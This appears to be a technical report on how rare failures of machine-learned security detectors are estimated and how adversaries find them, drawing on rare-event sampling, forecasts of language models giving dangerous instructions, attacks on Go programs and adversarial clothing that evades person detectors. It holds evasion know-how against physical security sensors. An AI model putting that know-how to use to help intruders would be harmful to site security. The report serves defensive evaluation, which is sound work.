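Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for the network, and exact verification had shown that 172 of them could fail and 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property missed the failures in 8 of the 172. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about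 two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling whenever plain sampling was feasible.

The method depends on the score to guide the copies towards failures, which it can't do if the inputs around a failure all score as far from failing. Where no natural score exists, testers can try to learn one from data, as *SCARCE* (2026) does for safety failures in language models. Using too few samples in each round can also make the result substantially inaccurate, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025).

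If a network can't fail, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen cutoff, and report zero. In one experiment, on a network that reads handwritten digits, the cutoff was e⁻²⁵⁰, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. No random process would ever produce a failure that rare. But even when the procedure reports zero, there may still be a failing input that somebody could construct on purpose.

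### Failure search with a learned predictor

Some systems are scored only as success or failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied two such systems in simulation. One drove a car round a track and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if the body fell over. Both had learned by trial and error, and one version of the humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 runs. By the 3/ε rule, random testing would need some 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than in the controller's entire training.

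Early versions of the same software fail often during training, and the developers already have records of these failures. Uesato and colleagues fitted a neural network to the records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure in the finished version, they drew 1,000 sets of starting conditions for the car, or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran only the set the network rated most likely to fail, and repeated this until a run failed.

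Across five versions of each system, the median number of runs needed to find a failure fell from about 1,000 to 5 for the car and from about 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. When the speed-up is calculated separately for each version, the median is 198 times for the car and 3,100 times for the humanoid.

The predictor can also guide importance sampling, but estimating the failure frequency was much harder than finding one failure. Estimating the humanoid's failure frequency to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. That is a 34-fold reduction, compared with 3,100-fold for finding one failure. An estimate has to cover all the kinds of failure that contribute to the total, so it can't stop at the first one as a search can.

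Random testing was also poor at comparing versions. Uesato and colleagues took 50 humanoid controllers from different stages of training and ran a random evaluation longer than the training. Of the 50, 36 never failed, so the results gave no way to rank those 36. Using the guided method, the researchers picked a controller more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. A buyer comparing two good sensors by random trials would face the same difficulty.

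The approach assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final one fails. If the final version has a new kind of weakness, the predictor won't have learned about it. Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem with an even simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked well, but one humanoid controller no longer failed under any of those conditions, although it still failed under others. The IAEA's recommended library of defeat methods could mislead evaluators in the same way if a manufacturer has fixed the sensor against every method in the library but no others.

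### Extrapolation from the tail

A fourth method estimates failures rarer than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied language models that normally refuse to give instructions for making dangerous substances. They measured the probability that each query in a test set would produce such instructions, even when it was very small, and used the highest probabilities to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to produce them.

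The forecast assumes that whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor, where p is the probability that the query succeeds. If the worst query in 100 succeeds 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 0.1% of the time, −ln p has gone from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Another factor of 0.75 gives 5.18 for the worst query in 10,000, which is a success rate of about 0.6%. One more gives about 2% for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set instead of two. They justify its form with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

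The study used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with measurements. For these dangerous instructions, 72% of forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth, and the share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The study's longest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude.

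Testers at a fence would have trouble collecting the data for this method, which needs a probability for each input. With a language model, the output is partly random, and developers can often read the probability directly. But a neural network normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same image, so testers would have to vary something, such as the background or the weather, or extrapolate the confidence score. With human intruders, they would have to repeat each attempt many times.

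The forecast also assumes that the trend continues beyond the data. A weakness that affects one input in a million and is unrelated to milder weaknesses will not show up in the ten worst inputs out of a thousand.

### Whose distribution?

All these estimates describe inputs drawn from a distribution the tester chose. Failure search comes closest to an exception. Uesato and colleagues show that with a perfect predictor, the fastest way to find a failure is to run the most failure-prone input repeatedly. A well-informed adversary would choose the same input, and its failure rate is the worst case among the inputs considered. But the search still draws its candidates from the tester's distribution, and Uesato and colleagues explicitly exclude inputs outside it.

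Other researchers acknowledge this limit. Webb and colleagues write that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, who may use failures that have zero probability under the chosen distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes a probabilistic measure specifically for settings without an adversary. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) bounds the chance of failure under randomly drawn image changes such as rotation and blur.

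Jones and colleagues mention that a tester could instead optimise inputs to make the model fail, but they count a failure found this way as a false positive if it is too rare to come up in practice. That is reasonable for a forecast about ordinary users, but at a site with a capable adversary, the same failure could be the most important finding in the test.

An estimate under the tester's distribution can still limit an adversary's chance of a miss if the adversary's choices don't differ too much from the tester's. Let μ be the frequency of misses in the test distribution, and suppose that no input is more than k times as likely to come from the adversary as from the tester. Then the adversary's chance of a miss is at most k × μ, because each input's contribution to the miss rate grows by at most a factor of k. If μ is one in a million and k is 1,000, the sensor's chance of missing an attempt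 is at most one in a thousand.

This could be useful against intruders who know little about the sensor and have little control over how they appear to it. It gives no protection against one who can pick a single input, because k may then be a million or more, and no finite k exists if the test had zero probability of drawing that input. In the example, an intruder who wants an even chance of a miss has to make some inputs at least 500,000 times as likely as the tester did. A very low failure frequency therefore means that an intruder would have to aim very precisely, but it doesn't measure how hard that would be.

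## Why can a failure that is rare by chance be easy to find on purpose?

How hard a rare failure is to find on purpose depends mostly on what the searcher learns from each unsuccessful try. Suppose the detector in the earlier example, where an attempt has six features with ten options each, misses exactly one of the million combinations. Someone who picks combinations at random and sees only whether an alarm goes off will need a million tries on average. Now suppose the searcher can also read the detector's confidence score, and each feature raises or lowers that score separately. The searcher can try all ten options for the first feature, keep the one with the lowest score, and move on to the second. This finds the failure within sixty tries, although it is just as rare as before.

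The shortcut works only if the score shows when an input is close to causing the failure. It usually does in neural networks for images, but not with Srivastava's scattered triggers.

### Adversarial examples and directed search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the alteration is too slight for a person to notice.

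Researchers usually find such examples with the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's score. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train the model, and it yields the numbers for all the pixels at once. The researchers shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, recompute the gradient, and repeat.

Many tiny shifts can have a large combined effect. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common size for image classifiers, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, since each pixel has red, green and blue components. Suppose that shifting any one value by a small fixed amount moves the score up or down by w. A searcher who chooses every direction correctly moves the score by 150,528w. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total is only √150,528 × w, or about 388w. The gradient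 gives the correct direction for each value, so a searcher who knows it can move the score about 388 times as far with shifts of the same size. In a real network the pixels don't all have equal influence, but random shifts cancel out in much the same way.

A searcher who can't see inside the model can still change the input repeatedly, run the model on each version, and keep the changes that lower the score. This takes many more runs than a search that can see inside the model, because each run returns only a score rather than the direction in which to change each part of the input.

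### The geometry of noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect a model that sometimes fails on random noise to also make errors on inputs close to ones it classifies correctly. Suppose we take an image that the model classifies correctly and add to each of its values an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Suppose also that the model gets one in a million of these noisy copies wrong.

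The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. Noise of about s in each of 150,528 values therefore puts a typical noisy copy about 388s from the original.

In the simplest case, all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, so only movement straight towards the boundary matters. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of s, as in every other direction, however many pixels the image has. The other 150,527 directions make the noise vector longer without bringing the image any closer to an error. A bell curve exceeds 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million draws, so an error rate of one in a million puts the boundary 4.75s from the original. Random noise moves the image about 388s but almost never across the boundary, while someone who knows the direction needs to move it only about 1.2% as far.

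The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers errors of any shape. Suppose the noise hits a set of images with a given probability, and we enlarge the set by adding every image within a fixed distance of it. The theorem says that the probability grows least if the original set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If such a flat-sided set contains one noisy copy in a million, enlarging it by 4.75s moves its boundary to the centre of the noise, and it then contains half of the copies. A set of any other shape with the same initial probability grows at least as much, so for any model that gets one noisy copy in a million wrong, at least half of the copies lie within 4.75s of an error.

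If s is a tenth of the brightness range, a change of 4.75s spread evenly over the image shifts each value by about a third of a level on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

The distance grows very slowly as the model improves:

| Frequency of errors in noise | Distance within which at least half of noisy copies have an error | Share of the typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 0.6% |
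| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00s | 1.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03s | 1.8% |

If the error rate falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, it takes a million times as many random trials to see an error, but the distance to the nearest error grows by less than half.

The theorem applies to the noisy copies and doesn't limit how far the clean image can be from an error. If all the errors lay outside a sphere around the clean image, for instance, that image could be 391s from the nearest error while the noisy copies were close to the sphere's surface. The theorem also guarantees only that nearby errors exist and does not give a way to find them.

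Experiments by Ford and colleagues fill much of both gaps. In all five models they compared, a 200-step gradient search from each noisy copy found errors at distances close to the theoretical limit. For clean images, most of the errors they found were about as far away as a flat boundary would predict. In one example, they added noise with a typical length of about 31 to a picture of a panda, and the model labelled one in a thousand noisy copies as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error 0.246 from the clean picture. The search found one at 0.189, and an error with a different wrong label at 0.024.

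A model for recognizing handwritten digits was an exception. Its developers had trained it to resist small deliberate changes, and it did, but it was less accurate than an ordinary model on images with random noise (78% against 97%), so resistance to one kind of disturbance doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

### Real images and real intruders

One objection is that a fence camera's pictures vary with the weather, the light and the person, not just by random noise added to one image, and nothing suggests that this variation follows a bell curve. Proofs of this kind need an exact description of the distribution, so researchers usually work with artificial ones. For example, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple synthetic dataset. No such theorem gives the distance to the nearest failure for a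 nuclear site's own test distribution.

An intruder also cannot set pixels directly, so the direction towards the nearest error may not correspond to anything a person could wear or do. An intruder may also control far fewer than 150,528 quantities, which greatly weakens the geometric argument. With six independent features, the typical noise length is √6 × s, or about 2.4s, so an error at 4.75s would be further from the original than almost any random attempt. The nearest error is closer than typical noise only when there are more than about 22 features. Nobody has a good count of how many features an intruder controls.

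We can still conclude that a low failure rate in random trials doesn't show that the failures are far from ordinary inputs. A directed search also needs neither a bell curve nor control over pixels, since the sixty-try search at the start of this section used only six features and some feedback. We would need experiments, such as physical tests on person detectors, to learn how well an intruder could do with physical changes alone.

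### Adversaries for Go programs

Attacks on Go programs show what directed search can do even when the attacker, like any other opponent, can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but did not use its weights.

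The researchers trained their adversary by having it play repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo and learn from its own moves. An adversary that always loses gets little feedback, so they started it against an early, weak version. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version or let KataGo search more positions before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It exploited a mistake KataGo made about when to end the game. The researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented this mistake, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched version, and it exploited an unrelated weakness in how KataGo judges large ring-shaped groups of stones.

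Training this second adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

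Ordinary use had given little sign of the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Even in the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the decisive capture.

The search took a lot of computing, about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, but it had to succeed only once. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

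### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023 this had made KataGo nearly immune to the original adversary. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. Almost all the adversaries that reliably won used variants of the same ring-shaped attack.

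| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and adversary, with more search | 4,096 | 4% |
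| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The 4% is a real improvement. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, an adversary's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions. But the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it attacked. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, at 512 positions per move, by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings.

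Defending against any one fixed attack took comparatively little compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. A tester who kept reusing the 2022 adversary would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the success rate of a learned attack from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak point.

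The tests by Tseng and colleagues appear to be the latest systematic ones. More recent news about KataGo mainly concerns ordinary play. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin had said beforehand that humans cannot beat AI in an even game, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. So the best human player needs a head start to win by ordinary means, while an expert who knew the weakness had won even after giving KataGo a head start. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a livestream remark, not a test, from August 2026, in which the professional Ke Jie claimed that deliberately chaotic play can still beat the top programs, even with a nine-stone handicap.

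An attacker also has an easier task in Go than at a fence, because a practice game follows exactly the same rules as a real one, while a simulated crossing only approximates a real one. A Go player also makes a hundred or more moves in a game and can adapt them to the opponent's replies.

### Prior study and transfer

An intruder may get only one attempt at the fence, since a failed one is likely to end in arrest. But if the detector is a commercial product, the intruder may be able to study a copy first, with no guards and no limit on failures. Wang and colleagues note that anyone who can run a copy of a commercially available or open-source Go program has the access their attack required. Testing a copy can also be fast, since a computer that runs the detector's model a hundred times a second gets through a million images in under three hours.

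A weakness that an intruder finds in the copy is useful only if the installed detector has it too. The two may differ in software version, sensitivity and camera position. The perimeter detectors that Eggers and Sample described build their model of what is normal from each site's own data, so two units of the same product may contain different models.

An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model but also works on another. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, notes that transfer matters most to attackers with little or no access to the target. Changes to input images often transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), changes designed to work on many images at once were about as successful, or slightly less so, on image classifiers other than the one used to make them. Changes to a model's internal calculations hardly transferred,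 but an intruder in front of a camera couldn't make those. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared 36 image models and found that examples made on models trained to resist attack transferred better than those made on ordinary models, so an attacker may do better to practise on a hardened detector.

In Go, the general weakness transferred to other systems much better than the exact moves did. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, though even those rates are remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs. Its success didn't always carry over between versions of KataGo, and Wang and colleagues suspect that each version has some unique weaknesses. People who understood the idea did much better, and used it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and at least two other programs.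 The original adversary also won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer, and further training against that network raised its win rate to 78%, even with far more search.

Averages like these are of limited help to someone with one attempt. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will work on an unseen model. An intruder therefore takes a considerable risk by practising on a different model, and less risk by practising on the same product with similar settings. The site's evaluators also can't tell without testing whether a weakness published for another detector affects theirs.

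## How far does the detection rate of learned detectors fall when the inputs are chosen?

Most published experiments on this question test person detectors, the software that lets a camera raise an alarm without anyone watching the screen. A person detector draws a box around each person it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score. Researchers run it on people in ordinary clothes, then on people carrying or wearing something crafted, meaning designed by a directed search to lower the score.

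A detection usually counts only if the score is above a threshold and the box roughly matches the person's true position. The results therefore measure how often the detector senses a person in a single image, with no operator to assess an alarm. They may slightly understate an alarm system's detection rate, because a badly placed box could still set off an alarm at a fence.

### Early digital results

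*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) reports the best-known early experiment. It tested YOLOv2, from a free and widely used family of detectors, on a public collection of pedestrian photographs. The detector found 26% of the people when a crafted patch was digitally inserted into the photographs. It found 87% when the patch was replaced with random noise of the same size, so most of the drop came from the crafting and not from covering part of the person.

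The detection rate without any insertion was 100% only because the researchers used the detector's own output as the record of who was in each picture, so people it initially missed weren't counted.

Thys and colleagues also filmed people with a printed version and wrote that it worked quite well, but they gave no rate. The input did not work well on Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. They point out that an ordinary test set contains no examples designed to fool the model. They think this is fine for a system that notices when elderly people fall, but it can be a real problem for a security system.

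### Thermal cameras

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes one of the better-controlled physical trials. The researchers adapted the YOLOv9 detector to thermal images of streets. They then filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera, in 100 videos, half indoors and half outdoors. The volunteers wore ordinary clothing, clothing altered to fool the detector, and clothing with the same kind of alteration arranged at random. The videos yielded 6,000 images, 2,000 for each set of clothing.

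| Clothing | Detected in digital images | Detected indoors | Detected outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| Altered at random | 62% | 73% | 77% |
| Crafted | 14% | 20% | 23% |

The middle row matters most for the meaning of a detection probability. If testers knew that altered clothing was a possible tactic and drew the arrangement at random, as a random trial requires, they would report that the camera detects about three people in four. The researchers, who had full access to the model, reduced this to about one in five after roughly six hours of computing. That is the lowest rate their search found, and the worst case for altered clothing may be lower.

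The 2,000 images in each set show eight people at three images a second, so neighbouring images are nearly the same and the images are not independent trials. A drop of about 70 percentage points is still far too large to be due to sampling, but the difference between 20% and 23% could be.

The result also depends on the threshold. The researchers counted a detection only if the score reached 0.7. In their digital tests, a lower threshold reduced the misses, but the crafted set still caused clearly more misses than the other two at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A site that lowered its threshold would also get more nuisance alarms.

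In further outdoor trials, with 1,200 images per condition, the detector missed 78% of people in crafted clothing in sunshine, 76% under cloud and 75% in fog. Miss rates varied more with posture, from 56% to 81%. Distance limited the clothing's effect most clearly. The miss rate stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres, then dropped quickly because the person became too small in the image for the crafted details to register. That distance would presumably change with another lens, so a camera covering a longer stretch of fence isn't necessarily safe.

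### Visible-light cameras

The setup in *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a security installation, with cameras mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, pointed down at people. The detector was YOLOv5, with a threshold of 0.5. Ten videos showed people standing, turning, swinging their arms, walking, running and sneaking.

In ordinary clothing, the detector found people in 100% of images for all six kinds of movement, so a test that varied only movement would have recorded no misses. In crafted clothing, the detection rate ranged from 8% to 36% and was highest for walking, because limbs kept hiding parts of the clothing and revealing the shape of the body. In a separate count, the detector missed 392 of 525 images with crafted clothing, or 75%.

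Some defences against crafted inputs retrain the model on altered images, and others remove suspicious regions before the model runs. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN. Two actors wearing adversarial clothes turned in circles in front of a visible-light camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96% of images. With the same set of clothes, each of the nine defended versions missed them in at least 64%.

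Some of the defences did help, since 64 is better than 96. But Zhang and colleagues also show how easily a tester can overrate a defence. In digital images, one of the nine defences still helped against inputs designed for the undefended detector. It no longer helped when the researchers loosened the limits on their attack and designed the inputs for the defended detector (an adaptive attack). KataGo's developers had the same experience with Go.

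Clothing can deceive detectors that use both thermal and ordinary cameras, even though a garment that affects the thermal image need not affect the ordinary one. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested such clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. Their tests covered four ways of combining the two images, from merging them at the start to running two separate detectors. On average, the detectors missed 99.6% of people in digital tests and 71.0% in physical ones.

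The second camera therefore didn't prevent the failure, although the drop from 99.6% to 71.0% suggests that real conditions make the task considerably harder. The experiments didn't test the clothing against a sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar or a vibration sensor on the fence, so they provide little evidence about combining such a sensor with a camera.

### Digital images and physical trials

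Detection rates still dropped sharply in physical trials on thermal, visible-light and combined cameras, but the size of a drop in digital images is a poor guide to its size in physical trials. Between digital images and real people, the miss rate fell by only 6 to 10 percentage points for the thermal camera and by nearly 29 for the combined cameras.

Many published detection rates were measured only digitally. *AdvTiles* (2026), for example, uses digital images to compare several kinds of crafted clothing across distances and viewing angles. Such comparisons can show which of two inputs is stronger under the same assumptions, but they can't replace a trial with people and a camera.

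The most thorough check of this kind uses road signs rather than people. For *REAP* (Realistic Adversarial Patch), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) collected 14,651 signs from real street photographs. They worked out the viewing angle and lighting for each sign so that software could add a crafted sticker as it would have looked in that scene. They validated the method on 44 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a real sign with and without a real sticker.

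The stickers were much less effective than earlier work had suggested. A small sticker raised the miss rates of three detectors from 4% to 15%, 19% to 34% and 14% to 32%. These misses include signs that the detector found but mistook for another kind of sign. Only the largest stickers, which were plainly visible, raised the rates to between 50% and 73%.

Hingun and colleagues also ran a simpler test of the sort that was common before, with an artificial sign pasted onto a photograph. They counted how many of the signs that a detector had found without the sticker it then missed with it:

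| Detector | Simple digital test, small sticker | Realistic test, small sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% |

The simple test exaggerated the effect for every detector, and it did not reliably show which signs were most vulnerable. Much of the gap came from lighting. Without realistic lighting, the stickers' success rate rose by 23 percentage points for one detector and 14 for another.

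Retraining on signs with crafted stickers helped a lot here. The retrained Faster R-CNN missed 3.1% of signs without a sticker and 3.8% with a small one, and a retrained DINO missed fewer signs with stickers than without. This surprised Hingun and colleagues, so they tried several stronger attacks, which had only limited success. They still ask for further research before anyone relies on the conclusion.

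Retraining helped much less with the thermal person detector. It was the most effective defence in digital tests, but it reduced the miss rate only from 86% to 75%. One likely reason is that the adversary controls more of the object, since clothing covers most of a person while a small sticker leaves most of a sign unchanged. The road-sign results support this explanation, because with the largest stickers one of the retrained detectors missed 58% of signs, up from 21%. Signs are also flat and nearly identical, which may make them easier to protect than people.

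Hingun and colleagues also object, fairly, that physical trials are so laborious that researchers usually test a handful of objects, under conditions that differ between studies, and can't draw statistical conclusions from the results. The trials with eight volunteers and with two actors are open to that criticism. A trial that was both realistic and large would need many more people and cameras than any of these groups used.

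### Angle, distance and a change of model

Crafted inputs work less well in conditions their designer did not plan for. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches worked best when the person faced the camera and less well at 30 degrees to either side. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found the effect erratic in trials with cut-out figures, and attributes this partly to ambient light and losses in the imaging process.

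Huang and colleagues measured the effect from all sides, with the person 3 metres from the camera. Two of their five detectors, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, missed the person from most directions but hardly ever from a few directions behind. YOLOv5 missed the person in more than 80% of images taken from the front and sides but did better from certain angles at the back. Huang and colleagues recommend a second camera with an overlapping view, which would help because someone who is hard to detect from one side may be easy to detect from another.

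Distance had helped the thermal detector, but these detectors became steadily worse at detecting a person in crafted clothing as the person walked from 5 to 30 metres away in good light. Detection of people in ordinary clothing remained stable over each detector's normal range. Faster R-CNN and D-DETR held up fairly well against crafted clothing at close range but not further out. Distance blurs the crafted details but also leaves the detector with less of the person to recognise, and which effect is stronger seems to differ between systems.

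Switching to a different model usually reduced misses more than changing the viewing angle did. The thermal clothing was designed to fool YOLOv9, which missed about 80% of the people wearing it. In physical tests, YOLOv8 missed 50% and DINO 19%. Huang and colleagues found that inputs designed for detectors in the YOLO family caused Faster R-CNN to miss only 4% to 30%. An intruder who doesn't know which model a site uses is therefore much less likely to evade detection than the researchers were.

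How much an attacker loses by not knowing the model depends on how they prepare. The thermal researchers designed another set of clothing against several detectors, but not YOLOv8 or DINO themselves. YOLOv8 missed 68% of the people wearing it, and DINO missed 57%. Keeping its model secret gives a site some protection, but less than the figures for a single unfamiliar model suggest.

### Unusual inputs that need no search

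Some inputs reduce detection without any knowledge of the model. In the thermal trial, the detector missed about a quarter of people wearing randomly altered clothing, instead of 7% or 8%. The miss rate rose by 19 percentage points indoors and 15 outdoors, compared with 73 and 68 for the crafted set. Wearing unusual clothing therefore accounted for about 27% of the total effect indoors and 21% outdoors, and the search accounted for the rest.

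Weather and darkness are another example. Huang and colleagues tested both in simulated scenes, with the person 8 to 12 metres from a camera pointed steeply down.

| Simulated conditions | Missed, ordinary clothing | Missed, clothing crafted for YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 6% | 35% |
| Hard rain | 7% | 28% |
| Foggy rain | 14% | 68% |
| Fog | 26% | 69% |
| Clear night | 31% | 67% |

In these scenes, an intruder in ordinary clothes on a clear night would be about as likely to be missed as one in crafted clothing on a sunny day. The figures come from a simulation and may not match any real camera, but poor light also reduced detection in the physical trials, where it shortened the range at which the detectors reliably found people in ordinary clothes by 2 to 5 metres.

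Posture alone had no such effect. The detector missed nobody in the ordinary-clothing videos, which included six kinds of movement, among them running and sneaking. This is mildly reassuring about walk tests, although ten videos can't rule out a weakness to some rarer posture. None of these experiments isolated the effect of partly hiding a person in ordinary clothes behind something, which would be one of the more obvious things to try at a real site.

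Testers can think of darkness, fog, odd clothing and cover without running a search, and can test each one separately. They can test a crafted input only after someone has crafted it for the detector under test.

### A learned tamper detector

Most of this literature studies cameras, but *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* (Halak, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes a closed box containing a small computer and sensors for light, temperature, pressure, humidity and movement. The researchers fitted models to the sensor readings to distinguish normal conditions from several kinds of tampering. The prototype correctly recognised those kinds, and it reported an unknown attack when somebody repeatedly shook the box, which the models had not been fitted to detect.

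The researchers then assumed an adversary who knew everything about the models. They used a second model to generate 50,000 sets of sensor readings meant to pass off one kind of tampering as another that triggers a milder response. The detector misclassified 8% of them. If it made the intended error, it would still raise an alarm, so the error is more like an operator misjudging an alarm than a failure of sensing.

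After Halak and colleagues added the generated readings to the training data, the detector classified all of them correctly. They don't report searching for new readings that evade the retrained detector, so the improvement may not last against inputs designed to evade it, as KataGo's improvement didn't. The 8% is a share of computer-generated readings, not physical attempts, so it isn't the probability that a physical attack with a drill would succeed.

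### From images to intrusion attempts

A person who crosses a perimeter appears in many images, not one. Suppose that the detector finds a person in crafted clothing in 20% of images, as in the indoor thermal trial, and that a crossing produces ten images. If the site raises an alarm after a single detection, and the images are independent of one another, the chance of an alarm is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

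If the images all succeed or fail together, perhaps because the person keeps the same posture and angle throughout, the chance of detection is 20%. If the site requires detections in at least five of the ten images before raising an alarm, to limit nuisance alarms, the chance with independent images is about 3%. The same single-image result is thus compatible with detection probabilities from 3% to 89%. For ordinary clothing, which has a detection rate of 93% per image, the probability is at least 93% in all these cases.

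Huang and colleagues offer some evidence, again from simulation, on how misses cluster. In their sequences, YOLOv2 typically missed a person in crafted clothing for about 11 images in a row, and at most for about 29. At 25 images a second, a common video rate, the typical run lasts about half a second and the longest a little over one second. A rule that needed only one detection would then have found most people fairly soon.

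Security software often adds a tracker, which links detections from one image to the next. Huang and colleagues tested four trackers. With ByteTrack, the failure rate rose from 8% for ordinary clothing to 89% for crafted clothing. With QDTrack, which makes more use of earlier images, it rose from 15% to 29%. With SiamRPN++ it hardly changed (5% and 6%), but that tracker follows a target by its appearance and does not use the person detector, so something else would have to find the intruder first. The system's failure rate evidently depends on the tracker as well as on the detector's own detection rate.

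A guard who looked would easily recognise the person in most of these images. But guards usually look because an alarm has gone off, so their judgement helps only if another sensor responds or they happen to be watching.

### Applying the results to a site

The table lists detection rates for single images or, for the tamper detector, single sets of readings. A dash means there is no directly comparable rate for ordinary inputs.

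| Study | Detector and test | Ordinary input | Crafted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2, visible light, digital | 100%, by construction | 26% |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | YOLOv9, thermal, physical, 8 people | 92–93% | 20–23% |
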